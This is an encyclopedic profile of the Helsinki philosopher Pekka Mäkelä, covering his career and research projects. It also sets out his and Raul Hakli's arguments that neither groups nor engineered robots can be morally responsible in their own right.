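# Pekka Mäkelä, Helsinki philosopher of social ontology and AI ethics

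## Training, posts and research projects

Pekka Mäkelä is a Finnish philosopher at the University of Helsinki. He studies moral responsibility, and nearly all his work on it concerns who or what can be held responsible. For the first half of his career he considered groups such as companies and committees. Since about 2016 he has also considered robots and AI systems, mostly in papers with his Helsinki colleague Raul Hakli.

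Being morally responsible for something means being a fit target of praise or blame for it, which takes more than causing it. A storm can bring down a roof, but nobody blames the storm. We would blame a builder who knowingly used rotten beams, because the builder could understand what was at stake and act on that understanding. A moral agent is a being with the capacities that responsibility requires. Healthy adult humans are the standard example, and philosophers disagree about what else, if anything, qualifies.

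Groups are the oldest of the contested candidates. Social ontologists, who study what groups, institutions and other social things are, ask whether a group such as a residents' association is anything over and above the people in it. Collective intentionality is the capacity of several people to intend, believe or accept something together. If twenty residents of an apartment block happen to rake their shared yard at the same hour, each just to get a tidier view, they are not yet clearing it together. They lack what Raimo Tuomela, the Helsinki philosopher under whom Mäkelä trained, called the "we-mode", which is thinking and acting as a group member, for the group's reasons. A resident in the we-mode rakes because "we" are clearing the yard, and she will move to a hedge she cannot see from her window if the job needs it.

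If the residents burn the leaves and the fire destroys a neighbour's shed, blame might fall on the man who lit it, on everyone who went along with the plan, or on the association itself. In his dissertation, Mäkelä argued against blaming the association. If a garden robot had lit the fire, the robot would be another candidate for blame.

### From the prisoner's dilemma to the doctorate

Mäkelä took his master's degree in social sciences at the University of Helsinki in 1998, according to the curriculum vitae on his university web page. His thesis was on David Gauthier's solution to the prisoner's dilemma, in which the police question two suspects separately. Each gets a lighter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess and end up worse off than if both had kept silent. Gauthier, a Canadian philosopher, argued in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that a rational person would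 become a "constrained maximiser", who cooperates only with those she expects to cooperate. Such people can make and keep bargains that others would not offer to someone who always pursues her own greatest gain. Gauthier thus explains cooperation through each individual's own interests, without appealing to the group.

Tuomela's philosophy offered a different approach to the prisoner's dilemma. People who reason as "we" ask what the group should do, and the group does best if both prisoners keep silent. Ilkka Niiniluoto, a Helsinki colleague, recounts in the obituary *Raimo Tuomela (1940-2020)* that Tuomela led a research group on social action as Academy Professor from 1995 to 2000, and that he made his name with exact definitions of notions such as group belief and the we-intention. Mäkelä became his research assistant in 1996, before the thesis, and stayed on as a researcher in the project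 "Philosophy of Social Action" until 2004. In the year of the thesis, the two published a Finnish book chapter on social action and the dilemmas of collective action.

They worked together for more than twenty years and published joint papers on group responsibility in 2002, 2016 and 2020. Mäkelä and Hakli also edited *Social Ontology in the Making* (2020) with Tuomela. The collection covers thirty years of papers, according to PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers. Tuomela died in November 2020.

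Mäkelä's stay in Canberra, from October 2000 to the first days of 2001, probably shaped the direction of the dissertation just as much. He held two visiting fellowships there at the same time, at the Australian National University and at the Centre for Applied Philosophy and Public Ethics. In December he lectured in Melbourne on Margaret Gilbert's account of collective responsibility, and a week later he and the philosopher Seumas Miller spoke in Canberra on Russell Hardin and others. In 2005 he and Miller criticised Gilbert, Hardin and Philip Pettit in an article in the journal *Metaphilosophy*. So he was already discussing his main opponents some thirteen years before he defended the thesis.

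In the spring of 2002 he taught the philosophy of the social sciences at Florida State University as an adjunct. He then spent a decade in fixed-term posts in Helsinki, working on other people's projects about trust in institutions, the evolution of cooperation, and the moral autonomy of groups. He ran a workshop series on markets and wrote with Simo Vehmas about what kind of fact a physical impairment is. He remained interested in trust, organising two workshops on it in Rome, in 2005 and 2007, and editing the collection *Trust: Analytic and Applied Perspectives* (2013) with Cynthia Townley. He later returned to the subject in his work on algorithms.

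Mäkelä defended his dissertation, *Collective Moral Responsibility: Against Collectivism*, on 22 August 2013. The American moral philosopher David Copp served as opponent, the examiner who questions the candidate in public. The dissertation rejects collectivism, the view that a group can itself be morally responsible over and above its members.

### Coordinator and vice-director

Mäkelä coordinated the Finnish Centre of Excellence in the Philosophy of the Social Sciences from 2013 to 2017 and headed the discipline of practical philosophy at Helsinki in 2018. Since January 2019 he has held a permanent post as research coordinator at the Helsinki Institute for Social Sciences and Humanities (HSSH). The university set up the institute that year as a joint venture of several faculties, according to the institute's self-assessment (HSSH 2025). It brings together researchers from different fields,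 looks after shared research equipment and helps with funding applications. Mäkelä's post is therefore in research support, and he has done much of his work on robots alongside it.

He also became the institute's vice-director in January 2023, for a term that ended on 31 December 2025 according to his CV. The HSSH staff page now lists him only as a research coordinator and one of the leaders of his research group. This is consistent with his term having ended as planned, but the page lists no vice-director at all, and his entry on the University of Helsinki research portal still lists him as both research coordinator and vice-director. He is certainly a research coordinator, and his term as vice-director may have been renewed, but this is unconfirmed.

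### Raul Hakli and the RADAR group

Hakli took a master's degree in computer science at Helsinki in 1997 and a doctorate in theoretical philosophy in 2010. From 2013 to 2015 he was a postdoctoral researcher in Johanna Seibt's group at Aarhus University in Denmark. Seibt and her colleagues were then developing what they later called robophilosophy, meaning philosophy of, for and by social robotics (the building of robots that take part in human social life). According to the University of Helsinki's *People* page, Hakli applied ideas about collective intentionality to how people deal with robots while he was there, and helped to organise the first Robophilosophy conference in 2014. After returning to Helsinki, he took up these themes with Mäkelä.

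The two had already taught a course on argumentation together at the Helsinki School of Economics every spring from 2011 to 2013. Both had also worked in Tuomela's group, and in April 2015 they gave a joint paper on planning in the we-mode. They turned to robots in 2016, with a talk in The Hague on collective responsibility and robotics and a paper for that year's Robophilosophy conference. In the paper's abstract, they drew an analogy between robots and human groups, which let them adapt arguments about collective responsibility to machines. Mäkelä had spent fifteen years on whether an entity that is not a human being could be a moral agent. Most of that work could be applied to robots, though whether the analogy holds depends on the arguments themselves.

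In 2019 the collaboration became a research group, RADAR (Robophilosophy, AI Ethics and Datafication Research), based in practical philosophy and co-led by Hakli and Mäkelä. Its current and former members include Pii Telakivi, who works on the idea that a mind can extend into its tools, Tomi Kokkonen, who studies the evolution of morality, and Kamil Mamak, a philosopher and criminal lawyer. Mäkelä co-wrote a 2025 paper with Telakivi, Kokkonen and Hakli about AI devices that do part of their users' thinking.

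RADAR brought the Robophilosophy conference to Helsinki on 16–19 August 2022, with Mäkelä and Hakli as main organisers. The two also edited the proceedings with Seibt. The conference theme, "Social Robots in Social Institutions", is close to Mäkelä's older interests because it concerns robots in schools, hospitals and offices, where people already hold roles and are accountable for how they perform them.

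### Funded projects

The project closest to his own question was "Ethical Risks and Responsibility of Robotics and Artificial Intelligence", or ERROR-AI, which he led from September 2020 to August 2024 with a grant from the Academy of Finland, the state funding agency now called the Research Council of Finland. According to the University of Helsinki's *Research* page, the project aimed to specify legitimate ways of dividing responsibility among the parties who develop and use AI and robots. The group proposed to do this by studying "actual use cases instead of imagined future situations". This meant focusing on systems already used in places such as hospitals and benefits offices, rather than on machines that might one day have the capacities of a person. His best-known papers on robots do consider such machines, though only to ask what would follow if they existed.

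REPAIR, a larger programme on algorithmic systems funded by Finland's Strategic Research Council, builds on Mäkelä's earlier work on trust. He leads the part called "Trust and Value-Sensitive Design", which runs from October 2022 to September 2028. In value-sensitive design, engineers work out whose values a system will affect and take those values into account from the start. His team analyses notions such as trust, safety and security, and is to turn the analyses into frameworks that designers can use. It works with the Utrecht Data School in the Netherlands, which developed DEDA, a procedure officials use to work through the ethical questions a data project raises. Showing whether the frameworks change what public bodies build will be harder than the conceptual analysis, and the project has almost two years left to do it.

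Mäkelä was also principal investigator for Helsinki in S-FACTOR (2021–24), a Nordic project that Seibt led from Aarhus, with partners at the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm and the University of Southern Denmark. The researchers studied what happens to a human group when a social robot guides its work. NordForsk, the Nordic body that funded the project, reports that such a robot can help a group be more creative. NordForsk's list of key outputs includes a 2023 paper by Fucinato, Niebuhr, Nørskov and Fischer, who found that teams were more creative when the robot gave its instructions with the speech features of a charismatic speaker.

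Mäkelä is not an author of that paper. According to a profile of RADAR on *Partners*, a page of the European training project EthicAI4CARE, he and Hakli ran an experiment with Aarhus researchers, but the profile gives no title, design or result. His published work in the field is conceptual, and neither his CV nor his PhilPeople page lists an experimental study of robots.

EthicAI4CARE (2024–27) develops AI ethics training for healthcare workers, and Mäkelä and Hakli are its co-principal investigators for Helsinki. Two newer RADAR projects began in the second half of 2026. Q-GEN applies quantum computing to breeding and biomaterials, and RADAR leads the Helsinki team on ethics and regulation. ETHOS is a series of Nordic workshops on high-stakes decisions that people make with AI systems, and on how to keep human responsibility for those decisions from becoming merely symbolic.

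### ETAIROS

The largest Finnish project on AI ethics in these years was ETAIROS, "Ethical AI for the Governance of the Society". It ran from June 1, 2019 to August 31, 2025, according to *Ethical AI for the Governance of the Society*, a record kept by VTT, Finland's state technical research centre. Tampere University led the project with VTT and the universities of Helsinki, Jyväskylä and Turku as partners, and the Strategic Research Council funded it. The consortium aimed to develop ways of steering the use of AI in society, study the obstacles to ethical use in particular settings, and produce tested design processes and governance methods. In its first status report, ETAIROS (2019) listed fields of application ranging from home care for the elderly to transport and national defence.

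The five partners received about 2.13 million euros in total for the second phase, from 2022 to 2025. Helsinki received 330,008 euros, about 15 per cent, according to Research.fi's *Ethical AI for the Governance of the Society (ETAIROS)*. VTT received 962,980 euros, Tampere 489,382, Jyväskylä 205,458 and Turku 140,406.

It is unconfirmed whether Mäkelä took part in ETAIROS. He does not list the project among the posts and grants in his CV, RADAR does not include it in its list of current and past projects, and the consortium's 2019 report does not mention him. The grant records name Jyrki Nummenmaa as the holder of Tampere's funding but give only the sum for Helsinki. None of this rules Mäkelä out, since a researcher can work in a consortium without holding its grant. ETAIROS is easy to confuse with HYTEAIRO, a government programme on AI and robotics in welfare services, which he does list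 and in which he was one of the university's representatives.

### Public and advisory work

Mäkelä's first public assignment as an expert was in January 2004, when he attended the Stockholm International Forum on preventing genocide as a member of the Finnish delegation, led by the minister of justice. He was an apt choice because he specialised in collective responsibility, and genocide is a crime that many people commit together.

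Mäkelä's invitations to speak and advise on AI began in 2018. That February he and Hakli spoke about responsibility in AI and robotics at the State Treasury, the agency that handles the Finnish state's finances, and in October they gave a similar talk in Joensuu. Both were also among the first members that year of FCAI Society, an advisory group of scholars and artists at the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence. According to FCAI's *Aurora AI plans to revolutionize public services*, the group offered ethical criticism to AuroraAI, a Ministry of Finance scheme to direct citizens to the right public services at turning points in their lives. Mäkelä also co-wrote a rulebook for organisations that share data, as a member of its ethics unit, for Sitra, Finland's public innovation fund.

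In autumn 2023 he took part in a Sitra discussion of AI and people's rights to knowledge, a dialogue at the Ministry of Transport and Communications on how to assess the social effects of automation, and a panel on AI and the running of schools. These topics concern a public administration that is buying and using software now, and they match ERROR-AI's emphasis on actual cases.

Neither his CV nor his publications on PhilPeople include a talk or paper with a title about catastrophic risk from advanced AI. The closest thing to a general public statement on new technology is a comment he and Hakli made about Q-GEN in the institute's newsletter, HSSH (2026). They called for frank discussion of what technology can and cannot do, so that people neither expect too much of it nor have "unnecessary fears". They were speaking of quantum computing and biotechnology and did not say which fears they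 meant, so the remark is not evidence of a view on whether advanced AI could be catastrophic.

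## What groups are, and whether they can be morally responsible

Collectivists start by claiming that some groups are agents. A company has aims, makes plans and carries them out, and it can go on doing so while its staff and shareholders change. Mäkelä (2013) sets out their usual reasoning in *Collective Responsibility*: moral responsibility requires agency, and certain groups form intentions and act on them, so those groups can bear responsibility "in their own right". A strong collectivist holds that a company can be to blame for a death even if nobody in it is at all to blame. Individualists hold that only people bear responsibility, singly or together.

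Ordinary speech supports collectivism. We blame clubs and nations all the time, as the philosopher David Cooper pointed out in 1968, and a club can outlast all its present members, so a statement about the club does not seem to be about any fixed list of people. But ordinary speech may be wrong, and the Irish political philosopher Philip Pettit has an argument for collectivism that does not depend on it.

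### Pettit's voting example

Suppose a ferry company leaves safety to a committee of three. Under its rule, an old ferry sails if and only if the hull is sound and the crew is properly trained. The members vote as follows.

| | Is the hull sound? | Is the crew trained? | Should the ferry sail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes (2–1) | Yes (2–1) | No (1–2) |

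Each member's views are consistent, but the majority views are not. If the committee adopted the majority view on all three questions, it would hold that the ferry meets both conditions but should stay in port, which would break the committee's own rule. It can avoid this by voting only on the two conditions and drawing the conclusion from the results, which Pettit calls the collectivisation of reason. The committee then sends the ferry out, although two of its three members think it should not go.

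If Ben instead trusts the crew and doubts the hull, as Carla does, the members' verdicts on sailing are still one for and two against, but the hull now fails by two votes to one and the ferry stays in port. The same individual verdicts on sailing can therefore go with opposite verdicts by the committee, so the committee's verdict is not a function of its members' verdicts on that question, though it still depends on how they vote on the two conditions. Pettit concludes that such a group has a mind of its own, in the modest sense that we cannot infer its view of a matter from what its members think about it.

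Suppose the ferry sails and sinks because the hull was rotten. Ben and Carla can both say they thought it should stay in port. Ann was wrong about the hull, but she had relied on an inspector's report that any sensible person would have trusted. Each of them has some excuse, but the committee seems to meet Pettit's three conditions for responsibility. It faced a choice that mattered morally, it could judge the options on the evidence, and it had the control needed to act on its judgement. Pettit argues that if we blame only individuals, some of the blame is left over, which he calls a "deficit in the accounting books". A company could even arrange its procedures so that nobody in it was ever at fault.

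Individualists can deny that there is a deficit. Szigeti (2013) argues in *Are Individualist Accounts of Collective Responsibility Morally Deficient?* that either the harm in these cases comes from culpable wrongdoing by individuals, whom we hold responsible, or nobody is to blame, though the victims may still deserve redress. In the ferry case, an individualist would ask who chose a voting rule that can send a ship out against the judgement of most of the committee, and whether Ben and Carla told anyone what they thought, and would consider the sinking a misfortune if nobody was careless.

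This is convincing for a group of three people. It is less convincing for a firm of ten thousand where many trivial lapses add up to a disaster, because the blame we can assign to individuals seems far too small for what happened.

### The critique of Gilbert, Hardin and Pettit

Mäkelä first criticized Margaret Gilbert's account. She holds that people form a "plural subject" when they jointly commit themselves to intending something as a body, as the residents in the earlier example might commit themselves to clearing their yard. In a 2000 article, Mäkelä concluded that this could not show that a group bears responsibility independently of its members, and that the resulting view of responsibility had counterintuitive consequences. He later called the article "somewhat immature and rough", but its main conclusion is hard to reject. A joint commitment explains why a resident who wanders off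 owes the others an explanation, but not how the plural subject could grasp moral reasons, which a moral agent must be able to do. Gilbert has since restated her position with earlier comments in mind.

Mäkelä and Miller (2005), in *The collectivist approach to collective moral responsibility*, repeated some of this criticism and extended it to Pettit and Russell Hardin, an American political theorist. They read all three as committed to the view that collective responsibility belongs to the group as a single entity, and they objected to that view. They argued briefly against Pettit, and two years later Mäkelä developed this case into his main argument.

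They also proposed an alternative, which they call joint responsibility. If four people push a car into a lake, each is individually responsible for the car being in the lake, but jointly with the other three, so no fifth party, "the group", is needed to bear the blame. In *Collective Moral Responsibility as Joint Moral Responsibility* (2020), Miller later extended the idea to large-scale actions, failures to act together, and chains of responsibility inside institutions. An individualist needs such chains to account for the firm of ten thousand, because they connect a clerk's small lapse to the manager who should have caught it.

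### The argument from autonomy

In *Collective agents and moral responsibility*, Mäkelä (2007) grants that some groups can have intentions, which individualists have often denied, and asks whether it would be fair to hold such groups morally responsible. He takes this test from the American moral philosopher R. Jay Wallace, who argues that agents are morally responsible insofar as it is fair to hold them responsible. Small children act on purpose, and we owe them fair treatment, but it would be unfair to blame them as we blame adults. Mäkelä suspects that something similar is true of groups.

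Hakli and Mäkelä (2016), in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, restate the argument. Autonomy here means governing oneself, which includes having some control over one's own values. The steps are roughly these:

1. People create a group agent because they have a purpose that they want it to serve.
2. That purpose becomes the core of the group's values. The members' decision procedure also supplies whatever capacity the group has for critical reflection, so the group reflects from a standpoint that they chose for it.
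3. When the group's attitudes come apart from its members' attitudes, that too is part of the design, because the members have good reason to want such a group.
4. The members therefore control the group's values and attitudes, and the group is not autonomous.
5. The group can act only through the intentional actions of its members, and each member keeps control over his or her own part.
6. The group therefore lacks the control over its actions that responsibility requires, even when it acts on its own best judgement.
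7. Since responsibility requires autonomy and control, it would be unfair to hold the group responsible in its own right.

Step 3 is a clever reply to Pettit, who takes the gap between the committee's verdict and its members' verdicts as evidence that the committee is independent of them. Mäkelä accepts the gap but points out that the members created it. Ann, Ben and Carla want consistent decisions, so they work under a rule that can overrule them.

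The argument gives two separate reasons for denying that the group is responsible, one about its values (steps 1 to 4) and one about its actions (steps 5 and 6). The reason about values is weaker, because parents give their children values too, and we still blame the adults those children become. Somebody else having supplied the group's purpose is therefore not enough. Mäkelä needs the members' control to continue, and he and Hakli do say that human groups always remain under it. But the present members of a charity founded in 1890 chose neither its purpose nor its procedures, and they may need a two-thirds majority to change either. No single member controls the charity. If "the members together" control it, a collectivist will ask what they are, if not the charity itself acting through its own rules. Mäkelä would presumably answer that they are many people acting jointly, and at this point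 the two sides are close to restating their positions.

The reason about actions is harder to answer. Pettit replies that a group can control what happens without doing the work itself. When water boils in a closed flask and the flask cracks, some particular molecule breaks the glass, but the temperature made it more or less certain that one of them would. He argues that a company can likewise arrange matters so that someone will do what it has decided on. The comparison leaves out the important fact that the captain of the ferry, unlike a molecule, can refuse, and so can the captain the company hires to replace him.

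### The dissertation's indirect defence

The dissertation's title page reads *Collective Responsibility: Against Collectivism*, while Mäkelä's CV includes the word "Moral" in the title. The dissertation consists of the articles of 2000, 2002, 2005 and 2007 and a new introduction. Mäkelä calls its defence of individualism "indirect" because most of it argues against collectivism. He reasons that if nobody has a workable account of groups as moral agents, and responsibility requires moral agency, then collective responsibility must be the joint responsibility of individuals. He also calls his individualism "rather weak" because he accepts that groups exist and does not try to break joint responsibility down into separate individual responsibilities.

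In the introduction, Mäkelä says he thinks the 2007 argument, although aimed at Pettit, applies to collectivists generally, because they share the assumptions about groups that it relies on. He also says it does not depend on Wallace's idea of fairness, since every account of moral agency he knows of requires self-determination and control. But because his defence is indirect, it depends on how well he has surveyed the alternatives, and a new account of group agency could reopen the question.

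David Copp, the opponent at the defence, had already argued for collectivism from particular cases. He claimed that we are sometimes right to blame a group when it would be a mistake to blame any of its members, and that this is possible only if groups are genuine agents. Mäkelä can accept that groups are agents, as he did for the sake of argument in 2007, but he has to reject Copp's claim about the cases. Someone who finds one of those cases more convincing than the seven steps above will reject one of the steps instead.

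### The papers with Tuomela

The 2002 article, which Mäkelä wrote with Tuomela, is the constructive part of the dissertation. The two gave necessary and sufficient conditions for a group's responsibility, based on what its members jointly think and do as members. They call groups responsible but explain that responsibility entirely through the members, which fits the rest of the dissertation well enough.

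In *Group Agents and Their Responsibility*, Tuomela and Mäkelä (2016) argue that a group has no body or feelings and is not literally an agent. But they say its members can attribute aims and beliefs to it and act on them, much as an actor takes on the attitudes of a role. They argue that a we-mode group that decides on its own basic goals, values and norms (its "ethos") can be morally responsible for its intentional actions in an "approximately intrinsic sense".

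On their account, a group is to blame for a harm only if it had a duty to do something incompatible with what happened, and its members knew this or should have known it. The group must also have brought about the harm in one of several ways. For example, it may have intended or foreseen the harm, failed to foresee what it should have foreseen, or failed to stop dissident members when it could have. If the ferry committee should have foreseen the sinking, it is to blame, and its members are jointly responsible as members, including the two who wanted the ferry to stay in port. A member can escape at least part of this responsibility by taking no direct part in the action and publicly opposing it beforehand.

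Companies are a less clear case, because most employees choose neither the ethos nor the leaders. Tuomela and Mäkelä treat the shareholders as the only autonomous party. They hold BP responsible for the Gulf of Mexico oil disaster even if the people whose actions caused it lacked proper information. Within a company, managers are responsible for what their subordinates do, while subordinates answer to their superiors only for their own tasks.

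On one important point, the 2016 paper is consistent with the claim that only human beings are moral agents. In his dissertation, Mäkelä rejected the idea that a group can bear responsibility independently of its members. The 2016 paper holds that a group's responsibility normally entails that its members are jointly responsible, and it denies that a group can be responsible in the full sense in which a person can.

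In their 2016 discussion of autonomy, Tuomela and Mäkelä borrowed an idea from Robert Kane, an American philosopher of free will. Kane thinks that we are responsible for acts that flow from our character if we formed that character through earlier free choices. Tuomela and Mäkelä suggest that a group does something comparable when its members decide together on its ethos. But in 2007 Mäkelä had argued that a group was not autonomous, because its members chose its purpose. In the 2016 paper, they treat much the same choice as the group forming its own character. The two claims cannot both be right if "the group" means the same thing in each.

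Mäkelä might be able to reconcile the 2016 paper with the 2007 argument by separating two senses of responsibility, but he would have to give up his dissertation's claim that his argument did not depend on the choice of notion. The 2016 paper uses "attributability", on which a fault is an agent's own if it expresses the agent's values. A company's callousness could be its own in this sense even if it would be unfair to resent or punish the company, and fairness was the issue in 2007. Mäkelä had not dropped the argument, since he and Hakli restated it that same year, though they introduced it cautiously with "it can be argued". The difference is most likely due to the joint paper that uses attributability being built on Tuomela's theory of groups, which was always more favourable to group agents than Mäkelä's own work.

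Tuomela and Mäkelä also discuss Copp's cases. They reply that such cases are rare and that we may still regard the members as collectively responsible. Rarity is a weak defence, because a single genuine case would refute the 2007 conclusion. In their 2020 chapter, they return to the question of when members' actions add up to an action of the group, and again look for the answer in the members' we-mode actions.

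### Later collectivist answers

Kendy Hess, an American philosopher, cites the 2007 article in *The Free Will of Corporations* (2014), where she addresses the worry that outside forces control companies. She argues that a company can act from its own commitments and reasons, and that it acts freely when it does. If she is right, step 4 is false. An individualist will say that the members built those commitments into the company, but Hess can reply that our own characters also have causes outside us. Much then depends on whether the members' control continues, as Mäkelä claims, or fades as a company grows and ages. Frank Hindriks, a Dutch philosopher who was one of the two pre-examiners of Mäkelä's dissertation, discusses the moral agency of groups in *The Social Construction of Collective Moral Agency* (2024).

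Marion Smiley makes a more radical proposal in *From Moral Agency to Collective Wrongs*. She argues that a requirement often used against group responsibility belongs only to one Kantian notion of responsibility, and she sketches another notion to suit corporations, clubs and nation states. Mäkelä's argument does not rule out this proposal, because he claimed only that collectivism fails as long as responsibility presupposes agency. He could ask whether Smiley's notion still supports blame, or only a duty to put things right.

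*Collective Obligations and Collective Responsibility* (2019) takes a view in between. It describes cases in which it is natural to blame a group but implausible to pass the same blame on to each member, yet it still grounds the group's blameworthiness in demands on individual people. This resembles what Mäkelä and Tuomela attempted in 2002, and it may best suit someone who accepts the argument from autonomy but still wants to say that BP was to blame.

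### Collective acceptance and institutions

Tuomela's groups require their members to accept an ethos collectively. The American philosopher John Searle explained institutions in a similar way. On his account, a piece of paper is money because we collectively accept it as money. Francesco Guala, an Italian philosopher of economics, prefers to explain institutions through rules that people have reason to follow as long as others do. He objects that at least some acceptance theories commit their defenders to an antinaturalist method, one that sets social science apart from the natural sciences. In *Understanding Institutions without Collective Acceptance?*, Mäkelä, Hakli and Amadae (2018) reply that a version of Searle's theory can survive this criticism. Earlier, in *We-attitudes and Social Institutions*, Ylikoski and Mäkelä (2002) had complained that Searle and Tuomela exaggerated the role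 of "we-attitudes" in institutions. The two papers are compatible, since a theory can survive Guala's objection and still give we-attitudes too large a role.

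## Whether robots can be morally responsible

Engineers call a machine autonomous if it can perceive its surroundings, learn from experience and act without an outside operator. Philosophers use the word for self-government, as Mäkelä did in his argument about groups. The American philosopher Gerald Dworkin defined it as the capacity to reflect critically on one's preferences and then identify with them or change them. A garden robot that clears leaves while its owners are at work is autonomous in the engineers' sense, but it does not reflect on whether a tidy yard is worth having. Hakli and Mäkelä hold that the engineers' sense is irrelevant to blame. On their view, if the robot burns the leaves and sets fire to a neighbour's shed, its responsibility depends on whether it governs itself.

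### Robots, animals and groups

On the question of robot responsibility, Hakli and Mäkelä think human groups are a better comparison than animals, which philosophers have often used. Animals are sentient like us, but they lack the powers of reasoning that seem to make adults fit to blame, so comparing robots with them tends to lead to the different question of how we should treat robots. A company is more like a robot because it can weigh evidence and plan, has more memory and computing power than any one person, and was made by people for a purpose.

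However, the part of Mäkelä's 2007 argument about a group's actions does not apply to robots. In Hakli and Mäkelä's view, a company always remains under its members' control, but a robot comes to act without its makers' continuous control. They therefore have to base their case on where the robot's values come from, which was the weaker part of the case against groups. They need to explain why it is worse for an agent to get its values from an engineer than from a parent.

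### Why they do not rely on a missing capacity

Many arguments against robot responsibility are based on the claim that robots lack something responsibility requires. Robert Sparrow argues that robots cannot suffer, which makes it hard to see how we could punish them. Daniel Dennett thought that a responsible agent must have beliefs and desires about its own beliefs and desires, and in 1997 he saw little sign of these in machines. Raffaele Rodogno holds that understanding morality requires having feelings and knowing when they are appropriate. Hakli and Mäkelä sort the proposed requirements into six families: intentionality, rational action, sentience, autonomy, understanding of norms, and sociality and personhood.

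Hakli and Mäkelä consider this a good strategy in general, but engineers can reply that they will build the missing capacity into the next generation of robots. Roboticists have said this of virtually everything on the list. Hakli and Mäkelä therefore suppose that engineers one day build a robot that is conscious, has emotions, foresees the consequences of its actions, and examines its values and adopts those it finds best supported by reasons. They argue that even this robot would "not necessarily" be morally responsible, because it also matters how it acquired these capacities. Their 2016 argument does not depend on what robots could not yet do, which would probably have made it age badly.

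### Ann and the brainwashed Beth

The idea that history matters comes from Alfred Mele, an American philosopher of action. In his *Autonomous Agents* (1995), Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys almost all of it. Her colleague Beth is equally talented but values many things above philosophy, for reasons she has worked out over many years. Their dean has failed to persuade Beth to be like Ann, so he hires psychologists to find out what drives Ann, and brainwashers to give Beth the same ranking of values and remove any competing ones. Beth now works as hard as Ann, enjoys it, and approves of her new life when she reflects on it, just as Ann would.

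Mele holds that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not. They are now alike in every relevant psychological respect, so the difference must lie in how they came by their values, as the history-sensitive view of autonomy holds.

Mele turns the example into a theory about pro-attitudes, which are the values, desires and preferences that move an agent to act. A pro-attitude is "practically unsheddable" if the agent's own psychology prevents her from voluntarily doing anything that would let her get rid of it or greatly weaken it. Only unsheddable pro-attitudes can be compelled, and a compelled pro-attitude is not authentic unless the agent arranged the compulsion herself. A smoker who pays a hypnotist to give him a permanent disgust for cigarettes has arranged his own compulsion, so the disgust can still be authentically his.

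Beth had values for the brainwashers to remove, but a new robot has none. Mele covers this case by imagining a devil who creates an agent with unsheddable values. Although the devil overrides no earlier values, Mele thinks we can reasonably regard some of the agent's values as compelled. He says the same of an agent whose values someone engineers after it comes into existence but before it has any control over its mental life.

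Hakli and Mäkelä think robots are in this position, including robots that learn. The garden robot may discover, to its designers' surprise, that fire clears leaves faster than a rake. But it learns by trying to maximise a reward function, a rule its designers wrote to score its results. Without an objective of this kind, the robot would do nothing and would have no motive to learn. Hakli and Mäkelä treat the reward function as a pro-attitude that the robot apparently cannot shed. If they are right, the pro-attitude is compelled, and the robot is not responsible for actions rooted in it, such as lighting the fire.

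### From diagnosis to impossibility

In 2016 Hakli and Mäkelä called their aim "diagnostic". They wanted to find support for most people's firm intuition that robots are not moral agents, without claiming to settle the matter. They ended by suggesting a quite different idea for future work, that morality may matter to us partly because we are weak and tempted to do wrong. If so, robots might be too consistent to be moral in the full sense.

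Three years later, in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, Hakli and Mäkelä (2019) made the stronger claim that robots, as products of engineering, "cannot be autonomous" in the sense that matters for responsibility. They say they are interested in what is conceptually possible, not only in present-day robots.

The 2016 argument does not support this claim about conceptual possibility, which has to hold for every robot that anyone could build. In that argument, they suggested that robots get their character through manipulation "by practical necessity", and what is practically necessary can change with engineering methods. They had themselves imagined a robot that emerges from artificial evolution, and it is not obvious that anyone would have engineered its values.

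### Genes, upbringing and design

The standard objection is that humans are also products of their genes, upbringing and surroundings. Hakli and Mäkelä reply that the kind of determination matters. An agent can be autonomous even if all its actions have prior causes, as long as its choices come from its own authentic goals and values.

Their most direct critic, Gudmunsen (2023), argues in *Artificial Moral Agency*, a Leeds doctoral thesis, that this reply misses the point. Those who raise the objection are asking what makes an engineer's influence on a robot worse than the influence of nature and parents on a child. They do not assume that prior causes rule out responsibility. Some philosophers answer that nothing makes the engineer's influence worse. Harry Frankfurt, for example, thought that what matters is what we are, not how we became that way, so even a manipulator could create a morally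 free agent. His view implies that the brainwashed Beth is responsible for what she does, which many people find hard to believe.

A more awkward problem for Hakli and Mäkelä is that philosophers who share their view of Beth disagree with them about design. Mele later imagined Diana, who knows the whole state of the universe and assembles a zygote so that the man it becomes, Ernie, will do a particular thing thirty years later. Ernie does it after rational deliberation and with ideal self-control. Gudmunsen reports that Mele thinks anyone who considers responsibility compatible with determinism should regard Ernie as free and responsible. John Martin Fischer, who also makes responsibility depend on history, agrees about Ernie.

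The most likely way to reconcile this with what Mele said about the devil is that the devil's agent cannot shed the values it started with, whereas Ernie perhaps can. If so, in Mele's theory, being unable to shed a value undermines autonomy, but having a designer does not in itself. Hakli and Mäkelä wrote that "precisely the fact" that engineers produced a robot's capacities undermines its responsibility. Mele's theory supports only the narrower claim that a robot is not responsible for actions rooted in values it cannot shed.

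The narrower claim has its own difficulty. Hakli and Mäkelä add, following Mele, that the source of the compulsion need not be an agent, so an evolved robot does not escape the argument merely because nobody chose its values. But humans also have values that they did not arrange and cannot shed. Most parents could not bring themselves to do anything that would stop them caring about their children, and evolution is a large part of the reason. If this makes their caring compelled, a mother who lies to the police to protect her son is not responsible for the lie, which few people would accept.

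Hakli and Mäkelä might answer with their own story of a tyrannical soldier's son who takes on his father's values and becomes a mercenary. After some years of killing he grows uneasy, gives up nearly everything he believed in and becomes a peace activist. They doubt that we can even imagine a robot doing this. But the son's unease presumably came from a sympathy for others that he did not choose either. The remaining difference is one of degree. People have many conflicting deep motives, so they can use some to criticise others, while the robot has one motive that all its others serve. This difference is real, but it is a difference in capacity, and Hakli and Mäkelä set out to argue without relying on missing capacities.

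Gudmunsen prefers the view that only interference by other agents undermines responsibility. He holds that an agent is not responsible for an action if another agent's action is the "causal source" of it, meaning the earlier factor with the strongest and most reliable connection to it. Your decision is normally the causal source of your going home, but not if a kidnapper would have taken you there whatever you decided. Parents are rarely the causal source of most of what their grown children do, although a cult might be. Most robots fail the test because their behaviour traces back to their designers, but a robot whose behaviour traced back to artificial evolution could pass it.

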